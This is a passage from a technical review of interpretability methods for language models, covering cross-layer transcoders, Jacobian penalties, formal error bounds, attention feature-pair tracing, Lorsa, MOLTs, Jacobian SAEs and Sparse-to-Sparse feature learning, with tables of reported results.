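| Penalty | One feature writing to four layers | Four features writing to one layer each |
|---|---|---|
| tanh of the joint norm | 0.96 | 3.05 |
| tanh of the summed norms | 1.00 | 3.05 |
| Sum of a separate tanh for each layer | 3.05 | 3.05 |

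Summing the norms inside the tanh barely changes the penalty, because the tanh is already close to its maximum. Applying a separate tanh at each layer would remove the reduction in the penalty. It would also remove the reward for merging real amplification chains, and it still wouldn't favor the model's true steps over a shortcut with the same penalty.

Another option is to penalize large differences in the number of active features between layers. Lange and colleagues note that this could force a CLT to learn spurious features for layers that do very little. The penalty also would not directly prevent skipped steps, because a CLT could have the same number of active features in every layer and still skip some.

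Limiting how many layers ahead features can write would directly prevent the longest shortcuts. If each feature could write only to its own layer and the next four, a feature at layer 2 could not produce a result at layer 20 by itself. Training would also take much less compute, because a CLT for an 80-layer model would have 390 decoder matrices instead of the full 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240.

However, a CLT with this limit can still skip steps that are close together. The toy network's two steps are in adjacent layers, so only a limit of one layer, which turns the CLT into PLTs, would rule out its shortcut. A short limit also splits long amplification chains into several features again. The best limit would depend on how far apart a model's real steps are, which probably varies between computations. The 2024 crosscoder experiments with limited windows don't help to choose it, because they didn't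 measure faithfulness.

Even so, this seems the most practical remedy to try first, because it restricts what a CLT can represent and doesn't depend on balancing penalties. Researchers could train CLTs with different limits on the same model, see which intermediate features appear as the limit gets shorter, and then test those features in the original model.

A more direct approach is to train the transcoder to respond to small changes as the MLP does. Olah proposes adding a penalty on the difference between their Jacobians:

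‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Comparing the full Jacobian matrices would take a lot of computation, but comparing their effects on random vectors gives the same result on average with much less. In the absolute-value example, penalizing the difference between the Jacobians removed the memorized feature, although it left some other features slightly distorted. Olah warns that a transcoder could learn to match the Jacobian with features that contribute almost nothing to the output. An exact match may not be desirable either, because superposition adds irrelevant effects to the MLP's own Jacobian.

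For a CLT, the result depends on where researchers measure the Jacobian. When the toy network's output is true, a small increase in e raises i by the same amount. The trained CLT predicts no change because none of its layer-2 features are active. Comparing responses at the second MLP's input would therefore reveal the missing step.

Comparing responses to a, b, c and d would not. When e and g are both active, for example,

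i = (a − b − 1) + (c − d − 1) − 1 = a − b + c − d − 3

which is exactly the shortcut unit, so the two respond identically. But the comparison at the second MLP's input would also penalize a CLT for correctly merging parallel work by two layers, because the second layer's real MLP responds to its own input and the merged feature reads only the earlier one. A cross-layer version of the penalty would need to distinguish these cases.

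### Formal bounds on the error

Most evaluations measure a transcoder's average error on ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff instead bound its largest error near a given sentence. They take the internal states produced by paraphrases of the sentence and form the smallest convex region that contains them, which also includes every state in between. A transcoder is δ-equivalent to the MLP if, for every state x in that region,

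max over coordinates |MLP(x) − transcoder(x)| ≤ δ

Searching for bad cases gives a lower bound on the smallest valid δ, and a formal verifier proves an upper bound.

On GPT-2, both bounds generally rose in later layers. The search found larger actual errors there, so the increase isn't just due to a weakness of the verifier. The gaps were usually larger for transcoders than for SAEs, which have the easier task of reconstructing their own input.

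Training can reduce these errors. Ladner and Althoff fine-tuned an SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 to keep its error small over whole regions, which lowered the proven error bound by about 90%. The average number of active features also fell by 81%, to 13.9. Yet they could prove that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would stay among the strongest under paraphrasing. Some of that instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself.

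These proofs bound the output error within a region, but they don't show that the approximation uses the same steps. In the toy network, the four-unit shortcut matches i for all inputs between −1 and 1, so a verifier would prove an error of zero there even though the shortcut has no second step. The proofs also cover only one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff leave CLTs to future work, and their regions are still too small to combine the proofs for each layer into a guarantee for a whole model.

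### A language model with known neurons

The toy network has only 16 inputs, while in ordinary language models nobody knows the correct features. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) studies a model between these extremes. The model has five layers and was trained on children's stories, and only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active on a token. This makes the neurons much easier to interpret. A language model that read descriptions of them could tell which texts activated them with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for the neurons of an ordinary model with the same loss.

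The researchers trained a transcoder and an SAE on one layer, with as many features as the MLP has neurons and the same number active at a time. For each neuron, they found the learned feature whose output direction was most similar.

| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized squared error | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Average cosine similarity to the neurons' output directions | 0.709 | 0.465 |

The transcoder also did better with other sparsity levels and selection rules, including ones that didn't match the MLP's own. This supports predicting an MLP's output from its input over reconstructing the output from itself. But the transcoder recovered the neurons only approximately, even with an error of 1% and the right number of features. A low error is therefore weak evidence that the features are correct, even within a single layer.

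Korznikov and colleagues did not train a CLT, but their model would be well suited to testing one. They searched for small circuits behind individual predictions on 15 further prompts, and in 14 cases found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that preserved at least 95% of the predicted word's probability. The median was 12 neurons. Researchers could train a CLT and PLTs on all five layers, trace the same predictions, and check which intermediate neurons each graph leaves out. Disabling those neurons in the original model would show whether the omitted steps mattered.

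## Attention, and direct maps between the features of two layers (2025–2026)

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they show what the heads copied but not why they attended where they did. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this omission made their graphs essentially useless.

### Two graphs that stop at attention

In the "Aunt Sally" text described earlier, the graph shows Haiku copying "Sally" after the second "Aunt", but not how the model picked out that token. Even small models with two attention layers and no MLPs can do this. One head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head attends to the token marked "Aunt". Earlier methods had explained this mechanism, called induction, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph can look like a step backward.

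The omission matters more when nobody can guess the mechanism. When Haiku is asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, it answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers searched manually and found three features that seem to be active on the correct option of multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that the answer depends on them. They suspected that attention heads attend to these features and copy the letter next to them, but the graph could not confirm this.

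### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. A head computes a query vector from the current token's state h_q and a key vector from an earlier token's state h_k. Leaving out a constant scale, the attention score is their dot product:

score = (W_Q h_q) · (W_K h_k) = h_qᵀ W_QK h_k, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

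Suppose an SAE expresses each state as a sum of features, each an activation a times a decoder vector d, plus a constant and an error. Multiplying out gives

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j) + terms with the constants and errors

where i runs over the features at the query token and j over those at the key token. With 100 active features at each token, this sum has 10,000 terms for one head and one pair of tokens. With 200 it has 40,000. Researchers therefore sort the terms by size and read only the largest.

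Kamath and colleagues also studied a version of the prompt that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". They found two separate interactions behind the attention to "Sue". "Mary" features at the query token interact with "token after Mary" features at the key token, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with each other. The cross terms are weak. As an invented example, suppose the query activations are 2 and 1, the matching key activations are 1.5 and 2, and the weights of the two matching pairs are 1 and 0.5. The score is then 2 × 1.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 4.

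How much a head attends to a token also depends on the other tokens' scores, because the softmax function turns all the scores into shares of a fixed total. If the only other token scores 2, "Sue" gets 88% of the attention. If the other token scored 6, "Sue" would get 12%, even though every term in the score for "Sue" would be the same. The method gives the terms for every token, including negative terms, but researchers still have to find by hand which other tokens matter most.

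They also need to know which heads matter for a given edge. Between two features several layers apart, the possible routes through heads multiply. With 16 heads per layer and the option of bypassing them all, five layers allow 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, sequences. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and connecting only adjacent layers. The contribution of head h to the edge from feature s to feature t is then

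a_s a_t (d_tᵀ W_OV^h d_s) × attention_h

In exchange, they gave up the transcoders, so effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear in these graphs. That part of the trace may therefore hold only for small changes on one prompt.

### What the pairs explained

In the "Aunt Sally" text, the important heads attend to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the key input of 3% to 10% of the model's heads, without changing what those heads copy. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts. The method also explains the preceding step, in which heads at "Sally" attend back to "Aunt" because first-name features interact with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr."

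In the multiple-choice question, the heads that carry the letter respond to the "correct answer" features at option B. These heads generally tend to attend to correct answers because of the constant term on the query side, and they do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice. Steering the "correct answer" features at the different options supported this explanation. However, the researchers couldn't trace how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because tracing the inputs from other tokens led to error nodes.

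Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers expected the model to recall the banana's color and compare it with the one stated, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the query input of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appear to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The eigenvalues of W_QK, which don't depend on the SAEs, also support this account. They are mostly positive for the heads that detect a match and mostly negative for those that detect a mismatch.

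These interventions are more specific than most tests of attribution graphs, because they change only where a head attends. But they cover a handful of prompts, and a head may have a different role in others.

### Sparse substitutes for attention heads

Tracing the original heads one by one could mislead if the model spreads one operation over several of them. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this in *Progress on Attention* with multitoken transcoders. Each feature reads at one token, moves its activation to other tokens through its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns, and writes there. When the researchers restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features for the same error, so operations do seem to be spread across heads. An SAE trained on two layers' heads together needed only about half as many active features as two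 separate SAEs, which suggests that operations are spread across layers as well.

A multitoken transcoder inherits its attention patterns, so it doesn't explain them. Jermyn and colleagues also tried to learn query and key features in matched pairs, counting only the interaction of the i-th query feature with the i-th key feature, so that the number of terms grows linearly instead of quadratically. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the effect, including some for surnames and for syllables that start with C or K. But the method could not reproduce the attention patterns accurately with few active pairs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead groups the interactions into a few low-dimensional components.

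Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, replaces the whole attention block. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes layers with far more heads than the original. Each head writes along a single direction, and only a few are active per token, much like transcoder features. In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues noted that nobody had yet reproduced attention tracing on open models. By April 2026, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University had combined Lorsa with transcoders, and the interpretability website Neuronpedia offered the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, 2026). For each attention node, the graphs list the feature pairs that contribute most to its attention.

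### A small linear map in place of an output vector

Attention heads can apply one transformation to many different inputs, but a transcoder feature always writes the same vector. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, propose an MLP substitute, the MOLT, that works more like a set of heads:

ŷ = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

The factor φ(e_t · x − b_t) determines whether transform t is active and how strongly, as a transcoder's encoder does for a feature. V_t then reduces x to r numbers, and U_t maps them back to full width, so the output depends on x itself as well as the activation strength. The sparsity penalty multiplies each activation by the size of the matrix U_t V_t.

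Addition shows the motivation. If a model stores last digits as positions on a circle, as in the helix account, adding 9 always rotates the position by the same angle. A single transform with r = 2 could apply this rotation whenever the second number ends in 9, whatever the last digit of the first number. Ten such transforms would cover all 100 pairs of last digits, for which a transcoder may need 100 lookup features.

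The best MOLTs for Haiku mixed transforms of different ranks. For every transform of rank 512, they had two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32. A rank-r transform has about as many weights as r transcoder features, so a MOLT with this mix and as many weights as a 10-million-feature transcoder would have only about 121,000 transforms.

On the middle layer of Haiku, MOLTs had much lower error than transcoders with the same number of parameters and the same L0. The smallest MOLTs beat transcoders that had 32 times as many parameters and were trained with 1,024 times as much compute. This comparison favors MOLTs in one respect, because L0 counts a rank-512 transform as one active unit although it can respond to x in 512 dimensions, so a reader of the circuit has more to understand per active unit.

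MOLTs also responded to small input changes more like the original MLP than transcoders did. Lindsey and colleagues compared Jacobians on 18L and found a substantially higher cosine similarity to the MLP's Jacobian for MOLTs. Larger transcoders did worse on this measure, while MOLTs were more stable. This is partly because a transcoder with 50 active features has a Jacobian of rank at most 50, while a few active transforms can exceed that rank.

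People can interpret when a transform is active about as easily as they can interpret a transcoder feature, but what the transform does is harder to interpret. To work that out, researchers need SAEs before and after the layer so they can measure how strongly each input feature affects each output feature through the transform. Accidental interactions made the raw weights hard to read. Attribution graphs worked better, but many of their edges ran through transforms that only respond to words like "is". In another case, a "France" transform connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature, which adds little to the explanation.

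### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

If SAEs are needed on both sides of an MLP anyway, researchers can train them so that the connections between them are simple. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one TopK SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output, and add a penalty on the connections:

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ_i Σ_j |J_ji|

Here J_ji is the change in output feature j per unit change in input feature i, computed through the real MLP. For an MLP with ReLU neurons, it equals the earlier sum over active neurons for the connection between two SAE features. The penalty pushes most of these sums toward zero.

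Suppose an MLP rotates a two-dimensional vector by 45°. If the input and output features lie along the original axes, all four entries of J have size 0.71, for a total of 2.83. If the output features are also rotated by 45°, two entries are 1 and two are 0, for a total of 2. The penalty is therefore lower when each output feature depends on only one input feature.

With 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the full Jacobians would have about a trillion entries. But only k features are active on each side, so with k = 32 only 1,024 entries per token matter. Farnik and colleagues derived a direct formula for these entries. On Pythia-70M, training the pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary SAE, so the penalty adds little to the time needed to train two SAEs.

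On Pythia models, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries in the Jacobians, while the model's predictions got only slightly worse and interpretability scores stayed similar. Stronger penalties mainly harmed the output SAE. The Jacobians were sparser for trained models than for models with random weights, and the penalty helped trained models more. The sparse connections therefore reflect something the models learned, not just the flexibility of the SAEs.

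A Jacobian describes only small changes. To check larger ones, the researchers subtracted 1 from an input feature's activation, which is typically 2.5. In 97.7% of pairs, the output feature changed by almost exactly the amount the Jacobian predicted. Many of these pairs probably had connections near zero, so a separate figure for strong connections would be more informative.

Farnik and colleagues did not compare their method numerically with transcoders, which they consider an answer to a different question. A transcoder feature identifies a computation inside the MLP, while a Jacobian SAE identifies which input features an output feature depends on. Their method covers one MLP at a time. The post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* extends sparse connections to CLTs. It reports that many of the features and connections were interpretable, but that in some cases feature splitting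 hid the direction the model used.

### Sparse-to-Sparse feature learning

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train the features of one layer to predict those of the next. Their method, S2S, reads the residual stream entering layer ℓ and predicts the stream leaving it:

a^ℓ = TopK(W_enc^ℓ h^(ℓ−1) + b_enc^ℓ)

ĥ^ℓ = W_dec^ℓ a^ℓ + b_dec^ℓ

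In a first phase, with 64 active features, training minimizes the ordinary error ‖ĥ^ℓ − h^ℓ‖². In a second phase, with 32, the next layer's encoder reads both the predicted and the true state, and training minimizes the difference between the resulting features:

‖TopK(W_enc^(ℓ+1) ĥ^ℓ + b_enc^(ℓ+1)) − a^(ℓ+1)‖²

The last layer has no next layer, so it learns to match the model's output probabilities. The second phase starts there and works backward, keeping each finished layer fixed.

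Kaneko and colleagues measure how closely adjacent layers correspond by multiplying one layer's decoder by the next layer's encoder and calculating the share of a feature's total absolute weight that goes to its five strongest successors. The results for GPT-2 Large include an end-to-end SAE, which is also trained on the model's output.

| Method | Share of top five successors | Output KL | Sentiment shift | Truthfulness gain | Training hours |
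|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.231 | 0.088 | 0.146 | 0.293 | 2.1 |
| Transcoder | 0.295 | 0.075 | 0.155 | 0.332 | not given |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.344 | 0.067 | 0.170 | 0.391 | 6.2 |
| Crosscoder | 0.374 | 0.060 | 0.178 | 0.412 | not given |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.327 | 0.049 | 0.174 | 0.432 | 8.4 |
| S2S | 0.545 | 0.046 | 0.197 | 0.498 | 3.2 |

The comparison matches the number of features per layer, the number active and the unique training tokens, but not the parameters. The CLT has many more decoder weights, so its lower scores are more striking. S2S passes over the billion tokens twice and the other methods once, yet it takes about half as long to train as the CLT. A control that made the same two passes but used the ordinary error throughout had a top-five share of only 0.314, so the gain comes from the new target and not the extra training.

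That share is a weak measure by itself, because S2S is trained for something close to it. A matrix trained to map one layer's features directly to the next's scored even higher, averaging 0.766 over eight models, but it changed the model's predictions more. When each method's prediction replaced the whole state after one layer, the output KL was 0.185 for the matrix and 0.048 for S2S. This test suits CLTs and transcoders less well, because they are trained only on MLP outputs, while S2S and ordinary SAEs are trained on whole states.

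For steering, the researchers found which features differ between positive and negative sentences, or between true and false answers, and added the difference at every layer while the model ran. They adjusted the strength so that each method changed the output probabilities by the same amount, 0.05 nats per token. S2S had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and was significantly better than every other method in 12. The end-to-end SAE often came second, so training on the model's output may account for part of the advantage. The truthfulness gains are surprisingly large. If they are measured in absolute accuracy, steering raised GPT-2 Large's score by 50 percentage points.

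Researchers can also use S2S to follow a feature through the layers. A feature for praise such as "highly recommended" had a clear successor at each step from layer 14 to layer 17, and the strongest successor received 27% to 31% of the weight each time. Language models classified a feature and its strongest successor as representing the same concept in 72% of sampled pairs, compared with 48% for the end-to-end SAE. But following only the strongest successors omits most of the connections, and the weights don't show which features are active on a given prompt.

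### How much of a layer each method covers

| Method | Reads | Predicts or explains | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | MLP input at one token | MLP outputs at that layer and later ones | attention |
| Score split by feature pairs | residual stream at two tokens | one head's attention score | competition between tokens |
| Lorsa | residual stream at all tokens so far | one attention block's output | MLPs |
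| MOLT | MLP input at one token | the same MLP's output | attention and later layers |
| Jacobian SAEs | one MLP's input and output | both vectors, and the links between their features | attention and other layers |
| S2S | residual stream at one token | the next layer's features | input from other tokens |

S2S is trained to predict everything a layer adds, but from only one token's state. At the layer where an induction head copies "Sally" to the second "Aunt", S2S can only estimate the result from what usually follows "Aunt". A CLT leaves the head in place, so its features in later layers can read "Sally" from the residual stream.
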